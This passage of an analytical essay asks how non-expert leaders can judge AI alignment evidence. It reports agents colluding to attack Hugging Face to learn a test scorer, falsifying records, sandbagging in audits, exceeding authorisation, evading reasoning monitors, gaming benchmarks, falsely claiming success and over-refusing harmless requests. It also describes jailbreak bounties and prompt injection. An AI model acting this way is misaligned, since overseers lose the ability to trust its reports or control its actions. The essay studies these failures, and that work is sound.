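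Discounting each result helps, but it doesn't correct for correlated errors. Suppose a cautious reader assumes that each test in the earlier example misses 40 per cent of misaligned models instead of 20. If he still treats the errors as independent, he will estimate the remaining risk at 6 per cent after three tests and about 0.01 per cent after ten. If the errors are in fact fully correlated, the real risk stays at 17 per cent, so with enough tests he will underestimate it despite his caution.

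A verification engineer suggested that part of the problem is less fuzzy than the paper implies. Engineers who test self-driving vehicles list the situations that matter and measure how many they have covered, and alignment researchers could do the same. The engineer conceded that this can't show whether a proxy is relevant and doesn't help much when a system behaves differently because someone is testing it.

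Another reader thought the paper too hopeful about better ways of combining evidence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts used data from a period when house prices had only risen to estimate how likely mortgages were to default together. More careful calculation wouldn't have helped, because the data contained no example of what was about to happen. Alignment researchers who have only studied models weaker than themselves may be in a similar position.

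### What an expert can judge and a minister can't

Alignment experts can check many individual results by reading the experiment, looking for mistakes in the code, repeating the work and identifying conclusions that go beyond the evidence. They can also improve an overall safety assessment and expose bad arguments in it, but they may not be able to verify it, because they have no correct answer to compare it with and may all share a false assumption.

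A minister can do almost none of this. Leike observed in 2022 that government funders, who usually have to decide without being experts, fund a lot of poor research and rely on paper and citation counts, which researchers have learned to inflate. Counting papers would be especially misleading in a field where ten papers may contain no more information than one.

A commenter on Wentworth's essay cited the atomic bomb and the moon landing as projects whose success a layman could verify, and Wentworth broadly agreed. But the commenter accepted that nobody yet had a reliable way to verify that an AI system was aligned, and considered this the hard part of the problem.

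Bowkis and colleagues propose giving laymen tasks that only specialists can judge, then measuring how much various aids improve the laymen's answers. Such experiments could show how to bring a minister closer to an expert's level, but not how to go beyond it, because the specialists' answers serve as the standard.

Suppose two panels of experts examine the same three test results. One treats the tests' errors as independent and puts the risk that the system is unsafe at about 1 per cent, while the other suspects the tests share a blind spot and puts it at 17 per cent. The minister can follow the arithmetic, but he can't tell whether the tests share a blind spot. If he approves the system and nothing goes wrong, he still won't know, because even the second panel thought there was an 83 per cent chance that the system was safe.

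## Which alignment results could a political leader judge?

Besides overall assessments, alignment researchers produce audits, forecasts, proofs, test scores, arguments and demonstrations that safeguards can be broken. A minister whose two expert panels disagree could ask for these instead, though a layman can judge some of them much better than others. He has to take the least on trust with real accidents and the most with philosophical arguments, and the order in between is debatable.

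### Incidents and demonstrations

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, and METR thinks they did so mainly to find out how their test's automated scorer worked.

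A leader doesn't need to understand machine learning to see that something went wrong when an AI system breaks into another company. If he doubted OpenAI's account, he could ask the victim, Hugging Face, which had no reason to protect OpenAI.

But he would depend on OpenAI for most of the details. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at its offices. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 records of what the agents did and how they reasoned, and it could remove non-public information from the published report. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond what the report noted. It also said it worried that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some of its drafting choices, but it stood by its conclusions.

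The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents analyse them. These analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also made up about 5 per cent of the attackers. They made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. METR could not rule out that the analysts had lied. It also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records, apparently as experiments.

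An incident can also mislead a leader about how likely the next one is. OpenAI said that about 95 per cent of the attackers ran on a research model it hadn't intended to release. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks were impossible, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. A leader might wrongly conclude that his office chatbot is about to do the same, or that the danger ends once somebody repairs the test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR thinks a fuller investigation should answer, including whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would prevent it. Such an investigation could take months.

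Researchers can also demonstrate a failure before it does any harm. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026, and researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive called the US Treasury secretary about it. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching the model off for everyone.

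The government lifted the ban about two weeks later, after investigating the finding with Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, many less capable models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model tested could do that too. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had selected to see the research report, said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that the White House had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model and that the company's chief executive had declined.

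The officials had seen a real failure, but they needed to compare Fable 5 with other models to know how much it mattered, just as Soviet leaders needed untreated fields to judge Lysenko's wheat. Anthropic points out in its *Fable safeguards jailbreak framework* that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, so the officials also had no standard to apply.

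### Prizes for breaking a safeguard

A leader who doesn't want to wait for accidents can pay people to look for failures. Anthropic did this with filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, the company gave outside testers ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to find one. The Decoder (2025) reported that none succeeded, despite $15,000 in prize money.

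In February 2025 Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 exchanges with the model in a week. Four teams won a total of $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a single universal jailbreak.

A minister who looked at the results in January would have seen two months of failed attacks. By mid-February, he would have known that the filters could be beaten. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the earlier testers attacked a prototype. The first result was also weaker than it looked, because the $15,000 prize came to less than $5 for each hour the testers worked. If nobody claims a prize, the safeguard may be strong, or the people who could break it may have decided the prize wasn't worth their time.

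OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) similarly offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. In *Bio Bug Bounty* (July 2026), the company announced that it was making the programme permanent and doubling the reward to $50,000. Testers have to apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement.

The company being judged chooses the testers and sets the questions, and outsiders might not hear about a successful attack. A government could fix much of this by holding the prize money itself, choosing the testers and announcing whether anyone had won. It would still need specialists to decide whether an answer was dangerous enough to count.

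These prizes are also only indirectly about alignment. They test whether people can misuse a model, but a model that resists every jailbreak might still have aims its developers didn't intend.

### Showing that a system is safe

Stalin could tell from one test explosion that his scientists had built a working bomb. A leader who orders a safe AI system wants to know that it will not cause a disaster, however many people use it and whatever they ask it. No single successful test can show this, although a single disaster can show that the system is unsafe.

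Suppose a ministry tries a system 3,000 times and it never fails. If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent. So at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the ministry can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million, the ministry would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

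Even this works only if real use resembles the trials. Real users may ask things that no tester thought of, and some will be trying to cause harm. A capable model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. More trials of the same kind wouldn't help with these problems.

Fable 5 shows how this asymmetry can affect a government's decisions. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others tested the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days after the release, the US government acted because of one much narrower jailbreak. Officials could see that the safeguard had failed, but to judge the earlier testing they would have needed to know how skilled the testers were and what they had tried.

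A leader who acts only on what he can verify will sometimes have good grounds to stop an AI system, but hardly ever to approve one. He may also discourage developers from looking for failures, because they lose most from the failures that outsiders can see.

### Planted-flaw audits

In a planted-flaw audit, one team trains a defect into a model and another team tries to discover what it is. A leader can check whether the second team found it, but he can't check whether his auditors have found all the hidden flaws in a real model, because nobody has a list of them.

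Anthropic ran an audit of this kind in 2025. One group trained a model to exploit known biases in the automated system that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that several teams of auditors discovered the objective, but that they relied heavily on samples of the model's training data. The team without access to that data failed. A government auditing a foreign company's model would probably lack that access too.

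A minister could himself set up a simple test of whether auditors can find flawed models. He has one group prepare ten models, five of them flawed, and lock the list of flawed models in a safe. He then tells the auditors that five are flawed and asks them to identify which ones. There are 252 ways to choose five models from ten, so auditors who guessed would have a 1 in 252 chance of getting all five right. The minister can open the safe and compare the lists without understanding anything the auditors did.

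The leader should decide beforehand what counts as passing. Auditors who guess which five of ten models are flawed will find at least four of them about 10 per cent of the time (26 of the 252 possible choices), so that result is much less impressive than finding all five. The number of models matters too. With only five models, two of them flawed, a guesser would have a 1 in 10 chance of a perfect answer.

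In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic describe an audit they ran on five models. Two of the models did worse on certain tests than they could, a behaviour known as sandbagging. The other three were sound, but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and accusing all three sound ones. They were then allowed to train the models as well, and after another 80 person-hours they got two of the five right. Random guessing would have done slightly better on average. Taylor and colleagues warn that so few models and a single team of auditors can't support any statistical guarantee, but a minister could easily have understood that these auditors weren't ready.

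The minister could more easily misread a larger experiment. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of behaviour, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in 56 models and had an AI investigator look for them. The investigator succeeded 58 per cent of the time with the best tool, compared with 35.5 per cent when it could only chat with the model. But it could make ten guesses about each model, and it succeeded if any one was right. The minister would want to know that before comparing the 58 per cent with any other figure.

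The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded up to 87 per cent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Whoever plants the flaws can therefore greatly raise or lower the same auditors' score, so the minister should be suspicious of a good score if the auditors' employer did the planting.

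A planted-flaw audit measures how good the auditors are, but the minister still has to work out how far to trust their verdict on a real model. Suppose the auditors catch 58 per cent of flawed models, never flag a sound one, and are examining a model with a 50 per cent chance of being flawed. If they find nothing, the chance that the model is flawed is still 0.42/1.42, or about 30 per cent.

Real flaws may also be harder to find than planted ones. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic gave its 2025 audit to AI investigators, which solved it 13 per cent of the time on their own and 42 per cent when many pooled their findings. Anthropic warns that the behaviours researchers plant may not be representative of those in real models. The minister would have to ask specialists how closely the two resemble each other, and they may not know.

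### Forecasts registered in advance

Researchers who claim to understand a model should be able to predict what it will do. They can write down the prediction, leave it with someone else and let an independent group run the test.

For example, the UK AI Security Institute used a simulation to test how often OpenAI's models would carry out an unauthorised attack on other people's software. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2 per cent. Suppose that before the Astra test one research team had predicted a figure below 5 per cent and another had predicted 25 to 35 per cent. A minister could see which team was right, whatever methods they had used, and would have some reason to listen to that team next time.

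The leader would need to know that the prediction was difficult. It takes no skill to forecast that a model will still sometimes flatter its users next year. He could check by comparing each forecast with a simple rule, such as assuming that the next model will behave like the last one. In this example the rule would have given 6.3 per cent, so the team that predicted 25 to 35 per cent would have beaten it easily.

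He would also need to see all the forecasts. If a laboratory registers 20 predictions and each has a 1 in 20 chance of coming true by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. The laboratory can then show him only that one. A public register of every forecast would prevent this, as long as the forecasters don't also control the result. For example, a developer that has promised its model will cheat less than 5 per cent of the time can keep adjusting the model until it passes.

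The most important forecasts are the hardest for a leader to use. A prediction that a future system will turn against its operators may be settled only when it is too late to act. A forecaster's good record of predicting next month's test results is some evidence about the longer-term prediction, but a leader can't tell how much.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians can now write proofs in a form that a computer can check. Programs such as Lean, called proof assistants, test every step against a small set of logical rules and reject the proof if any step fails. A minister could have three universities run the checker independently. If all three reported that it accepted the proof, he would have very little reason to doubt it, even if it was written by an AI system or a mathematician he distrusted.

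A political leader given a valid proof would still have to find out what it proved. Suppose a company promises software that sorts a list of names, and proves that the output is always in alphabetical order. The proof could be flawless even if the software were useless, because a program that always returns an empty list meets that description. The company also needed to prove that the output contains exactly the names that went in.

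Experts can make subtler mistakes of this kind. In 2017 the Belgian researcher Mathy Vanhoef announced a serious weakness in WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. Other researchers had proved years earlier that the exchange devices use to agree on a key was secure. Their proofs were valid but didn't cover how a device installs the key once it has it, which is where the weakness lay.

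Writing the right statement to prove is much harder for alignment. Researchers can prove that small changes to a picture won't change how a particular image classifier labels it, but such a proof doesn't show what a system would do with access to a bank account. To prove that an AI system will not cause serious harm, somebody would have to define harm mathematically and describe the world in which the system acts. Nobody has a definition that specialists accept. A developer could call its theorem "Safety of the model", and the checker would accept it without examining whether the title fits the statement.

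A minister could therefore be nearly certain that a theorem was true without knowing whether it mattered. He would still need specialists to judge that, though reading a one-page statement and its assumptions is easier for them than reading a thousand pages of proof.

### Test scores

A minister can read a test score but usually can't tell what the test measured. In September 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond what it was authorized to do and didn't always describe its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

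Giving up a launch is expensive, so a leader has more reason to believe OpenAI when it says a model did badly than when it says a model did well. But he can see only the decision not to release the model. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the press report that broke the story did not name. If OpenAI had quietly lowered its safety standard and released the model, an outsider who knew only what the company announced couldn't have detected the change.

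He would also have trouble deciding which score to look at. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model had improved at finishing tasks instead of stopping early, and Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. A developer that wanted to release the model could have announced only the improvement. A new model that matched its predecessor wouldn't necessarily be safe either, because the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2 per cent of the institute's simulated runs.

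It helps that a government body produced that score, but it still needs some interpretation. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced the results. A model might behave worse in a simulation because no real person would be hurt, or better because it expected to be watched. A minister who knew only that the figure had risen from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent would be right to worry, but he couldn't convert it into a rate of real attacks. The question tests that China's regulator requires also produce scores, and a high score depends just as much on what the questions cover.

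### Interpretability findings

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, not just what it writes. They might report that a certain pattern of activity appears when the model is being deceptive. If they are right, this could reveal a flaw that doesn't show in conversation. A minister would see a labeled chart, much as Beria saw a needle move at the first Soviet reactor, and would have to trust the researchers that the label was correct.

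Labels can be wrong even when the researchers are honest. In the audit by Taylor and colleagues, a deception detector correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models. It also wrongly flagged models that were not sandbagging, because the team preparing them had given them harmless habits such as using double negatives. The auditors found the detector's results hard to trust, although it partly worked. Richter's Geiger counter had a similar fault, since it responded to an ordinary electric arc.

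An audit of a model with a deliberately planted flaw can show a layman whether interpretability tools are useful, because he only has to compare how often auditors succeed with and without them. The results so far conflict. Anthropic found that these tools were important in solving its 2025 audit. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the best of them helped with some models, but that tools for examining a model's internals did worse overall than the best tools for questioning it. One technique, meant to make the model more honest by altering its internal activity, cut the investigator's success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent.

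They also found that a tool could produce good clues when tested alone and still not help the investigator, which sometimes didn't use it or couldn't separate the clues from the noise. A laboratory demonstration could therefore mislead a minister. The researchers may choose an example where the tool clearly picks out a hidden thought, and he won't see how it performs when nobody knows where to look.

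### Overall assessments and conceptual arguments

A leader who must decide whether to allow a system will want all the evidence combined into one safety assessment, which even experts can't check against a correct answer. He can read the conclusion and see who signed it, but two honest assessments may reach different conclusions.

OpenAI concluded from its own alignment evaluations that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In the UK institute's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both findings may be accurate, because the tests covered different situations. OpenAI also reported that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their reasoning when researchers told them to try. A minister would have to decide how much weight to give each finding, and could do so only by choosing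 whom to believe.

He is even less able to judge a conceptual argument. Some researchers argue that a capable system with the wrong aims would behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Good behaviour in tests can't refute this, because such a system would behave well in tests too. The argument might still be the most important thing anyone tells him, but he will probably judge it by how well it is put and whether he likes the conclusion, as Stalin judged theories of heredity by whether they sounded Marxist.

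A political leader can better judge an alignment argument by asking what it would lead him to expect. Someone who had warned that AI agents might work together to cheat their evaluators could have registered that as a forecast, and the Hugging Face incident would have confirmed it. That would have been a good reason to take them more seriously, though it wouldn't have shown that the rest of their argument was right.

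The table gives rough judgements of how well each kind of result meets the four conditions, as developers and researchers usually produce it today. A government could improve several of the scores by running its own prizes and audits. Prizes and audits score better than incidents on some conditions because people can plan them, but incidents are listed first because outsiders can confirm what happened.

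| Result | Test fixed in advance | Visible to a layman | Out of the hands of those judged | In time to act on | What the leader still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident or demonstrated failure | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Partly, since an incident comes after the harm | Cause, severity and whether the fix works |
| Safeguard prize | Yes | Yes, if someone wins | Partly | Yes | That able people tried hard |
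| Planted-flaw audit | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | That real flaws resemble planted ones |
| Registered forecast | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | That the forecast was difficult and relevant |
| Machine-checked proof | Partly | Only that the checker accepts it | Yes, for the checking | Yes, if anyone can produce one | That the statement is the right one |
| Test score | Partly | Only the number | Partly | Yes | That the test reflects real use |
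| Interpretability finding | Rarely | No | Rarely | Partly | What the pattern means |
| Overall safety assessment | Rarely | No | Partly | Partly, since errors may show only after release | How the experts weighed the evidence |
| Conceptual argument | No | No | No | Rarely | Nearly everything |

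## What happens when alignment research is directed by a score?

A superior who can't judge an argument about AI safety can still choose a test and tell researchers to improve the score. Researchers working with Anthropic tried this in 2026 with AI agents doing the research. The agents scored well above what people had managed in the same experiments. The gains carried over unevenly to other settings, and some agents raised their scores by cheating.

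### A single score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem that people may face once AI systems are smarter than they are: how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. A small model looked at pairs of chat replies and guessed which reply people would prefer. A larger model then learned from these guesses, some of which were wrong. The score measured how far a method overcame the bad teaching:

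score = (student's result − weak teacher's result) / (student's result with correct answers − weak teacher's result)

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the larger model would reach 80 per cent by learning from correct answers, a method that gets it to 75 per cent scores 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a best score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. A superior who saw only these numbers would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

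Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and programming questions, adjusting the settings but not the method. The best idea worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. They also took an idea that had scored 0.78 and tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The result improved by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they adapted the idea poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking the model for its preferences.

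The agents also found ways to cheat, none of which the authors had predicted. On the mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they didn't need the weak teacher. On the programming questions, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They could also discover correct answers through the scoring service by changing one answer, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when agents were allowed about ten for hundreds of hours of work.

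The 0.97 score came from the chat replies, which the researchers used because they were harder to cheat on. But the agents could submit as often as they liked there too, so part of the score may reflect lucky runs. On mathematics and programming, a second test with harder questions didn't expose the shortcuts because the same patterns held there.

### Ten failures and a hidden test

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, made the score harder to game and applied the approach to ten known failures of AI models. They chose failures that researchers could already measure with public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They thought a shortage of human time was holding this work back, and that AI systems could do it fairly safely because a test fixed beforehand would decide whether a repair had worked. Bowkis and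 colleagues, by contrast, had warned that people may miss an agent's mistakes on fuzzy tasks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner called the judge "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" in an earlier version of their paper, titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The retitled version drops this phrase, which seems right because fallible humans choose the benchmarks.

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model that had the problem. Each agent read earlier research and wrote down its method, and another copy of Claude checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see all the scores and build on each other's work. They knew which benchmarks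 counted but couldn't see the questions.

Each score combined three to five benchmarks. The researchers calculated what share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80, 80 and 10 per cent of three gaps has an ordinary average of 57 per cent but a geometric mean of 40 per cent. A method that leaves any one benchmark unimproved scores zero.

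The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, as Chen and colleagues report:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it privately knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
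| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
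| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's belief instead of keeping to the truth | 26% |

For all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the original model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to tempt another into misbehaving and a judge model rates the conversation. The trained models did better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both the tempter and the judge, so Anthropic's models carried out the audits as well as doing the research and approving the code.

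The variety of benchmarks mattered a great deal. When agents targeted a single prompt injection benchmark, their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. A superior relying on the target benchmark alone would have greatly overestimated how well the method worked.

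In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, some methods raised the score by making the model refuse far more requests, including harmless ones. In the worst case, the model answered only 6 per cent of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues used a separate check to reject these methods. Without it, a superior who had asked only for fewer jailbreaks might well have chosen one of the rejected methods, since on two of the three benchmarks they closed much more of the gap than the methods that passed.

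Even with several targets, the agents did some damage that the main score didn't count. The trained models appeared worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers tested for this, but they used only 200 questions, so their check would miss any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

Higher benchmark scores also became less informative about safety near the top. On an audit scale of 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the original model scored 8.7 for prompt injection. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking brought this down to 2.5, and the winning method to 2.1. For deception, the middle method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference that could be chance. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they leave the question open. But a superior who pushed for every extra benchmark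 point might gain very little safety from the last ones.

After the runs, an AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods and flagged suspected cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each flagged record in full and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4 per cent of all methods. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a banned step from the reviewer. One lucky resubmission reached the top three for its failure, but none of the 39 became a reported result. The count includes only cheating that the monitor recognised, and the authors note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

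### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and produced 30. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

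The comparison favored the agents, so a superior who saw only these results might wrongly dismiss his human researchers. The people had to submit their ideas without seeing how they performed, while the agents tested roughly 150 methods for each failure and kept the best. Picking the method with the highest score makes that method look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it really was. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were also much the same, since both trained the model to give the same answers under pressure as it already gave without pressure.

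Chen and colleagues therefore suggest a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents look for promising methods, and people refine those methods. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. In the weak-teacher experiment, however, agents had done much better when each began with a different broad direction, so it is unclear how much guidance they need.

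Another experiment was closer to what an AI developer might order. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, it found a method that scored 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But this score came from Petri audits, so Petri was now the target rather than an unseen test. Anthropic calls the results as a whole "early positive signals" and notes that the researchers didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

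### Research questions without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running this model. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how controllable they are. The other, further from alignment, was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a major conference.

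The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, fixed faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added qualifications instead of rethinking the research, and both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents even dropped attractive claims that their experiments contradicted.

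A superior would still have found plenty to count, such as experiments and finished manuscripts. He might also have seen a favourable review, because one AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited it in their final reports, although other tools were much more critical. The agents' own AI reviewer would have been a better guide, since it never recommended acceptance. But because both papers were bad, we can't tell whether it would have recognised a good one.

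Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into runaway superintelligence. However, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when it tried one of the questions. The tasks, software and budgets differed from those in Chen's experiment, so we can't attribute the whole contrast to the missing score. The contrast is still a good reason not to assume that agents that excel at measurable problems can handle open ones.

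### Tasks that nobody can complete

An agent may also report success on work it hasn't done. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures on impossible coding tasks from system cards, the safety reports developers publish with new models. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of one set of impossible problems. If every attempt had worked, a superior who counted passed tests would have credited the model with solving those problems.

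Instructions can change these rates considerably. Without an instruction not to cheat, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both had a cheating rate of 45 per cent. When the testers added one, the rate fell to 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.7 but only to 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6.

False claims may do more harm in research than in ordinary programming, because a larger share of research tasks may be impossible. Suppose a model completes 80 per cent of possible tasks and reports honestly on all the possible ones but, like GPT-5.5, falsely claims success on 29 per cent of impossible ones. If 10 per cent of its tasks are impossible, about 4 per cent of its claims of success are false, and that share rises to 59 per cent if 80 per cent of its tasks are impossible.

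Bad behaviour is much rarer in everyday work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. One example was making up research results. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

### Will scores draw attention away from other problems?

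These experiments give a government some reason for optimism. Deception and jailbreaks are problems people care about, and researchers could measure them well enough for agents to make real progress. A minister could order a reduction in deception, have an outside body keep some of the test questions secret, and pay for improvement on those. He would need specialists to write the questions, but he wouldn't have to trust the researchers' explanation of their method. Wen and colleagues add that working on well-defined problems leaves people less time for vaguer ones that need human judgement. Agents could free up that time by taking over the well-defined work.

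But cheap agents could also draw money towards whatever has a score. A superior can buy about 37 hours of an agent's work for the price of one hour of a person's, and he also gets a score that visibly rises. If he rewards visible progress, human researchers may move to scored problems too, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of workers with several tasks would predict. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have no target when a failure is new, or too mild in current models for anyone to have built a test. They also expect failures that appear only over days of independent work to be slow to measure, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability. None of these studies measured whether researchers' attention has shifted.

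The outcome depends largely on whether the superior also pays people to turn vague worries into tests. Wen and colleagues think that designing evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research. Designing them is itself a fuzzy task, and a superior who is a layman can't tell a good benchmark from a bad one by looking at the scores. He could fund several groups to write tests separately, then check whether a method that does well on one group's tests also does well on the others'. That would have exposed the prompt-injection method that worked on only one benchmark, but it wouldn't reveal a failure that no group had thought of.

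## What does China's generative AI security assessment check?

China already requires companies to reach fixed scores before they offer a chatbot to the public. The Interim Measures it issued in July 2023 cover generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Before release, providers must file the service and a security assessment with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The Chinese word for "security" also means "safety", so translations of the rules use both.

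### Who files and who tests

Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a double procedure, in which a provider files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial CAC. A company that builds an application on somebody else's filed model usually only has to register it. But if it changes the model's weights, it will probably need a full filing, according to a commercial guide, AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*

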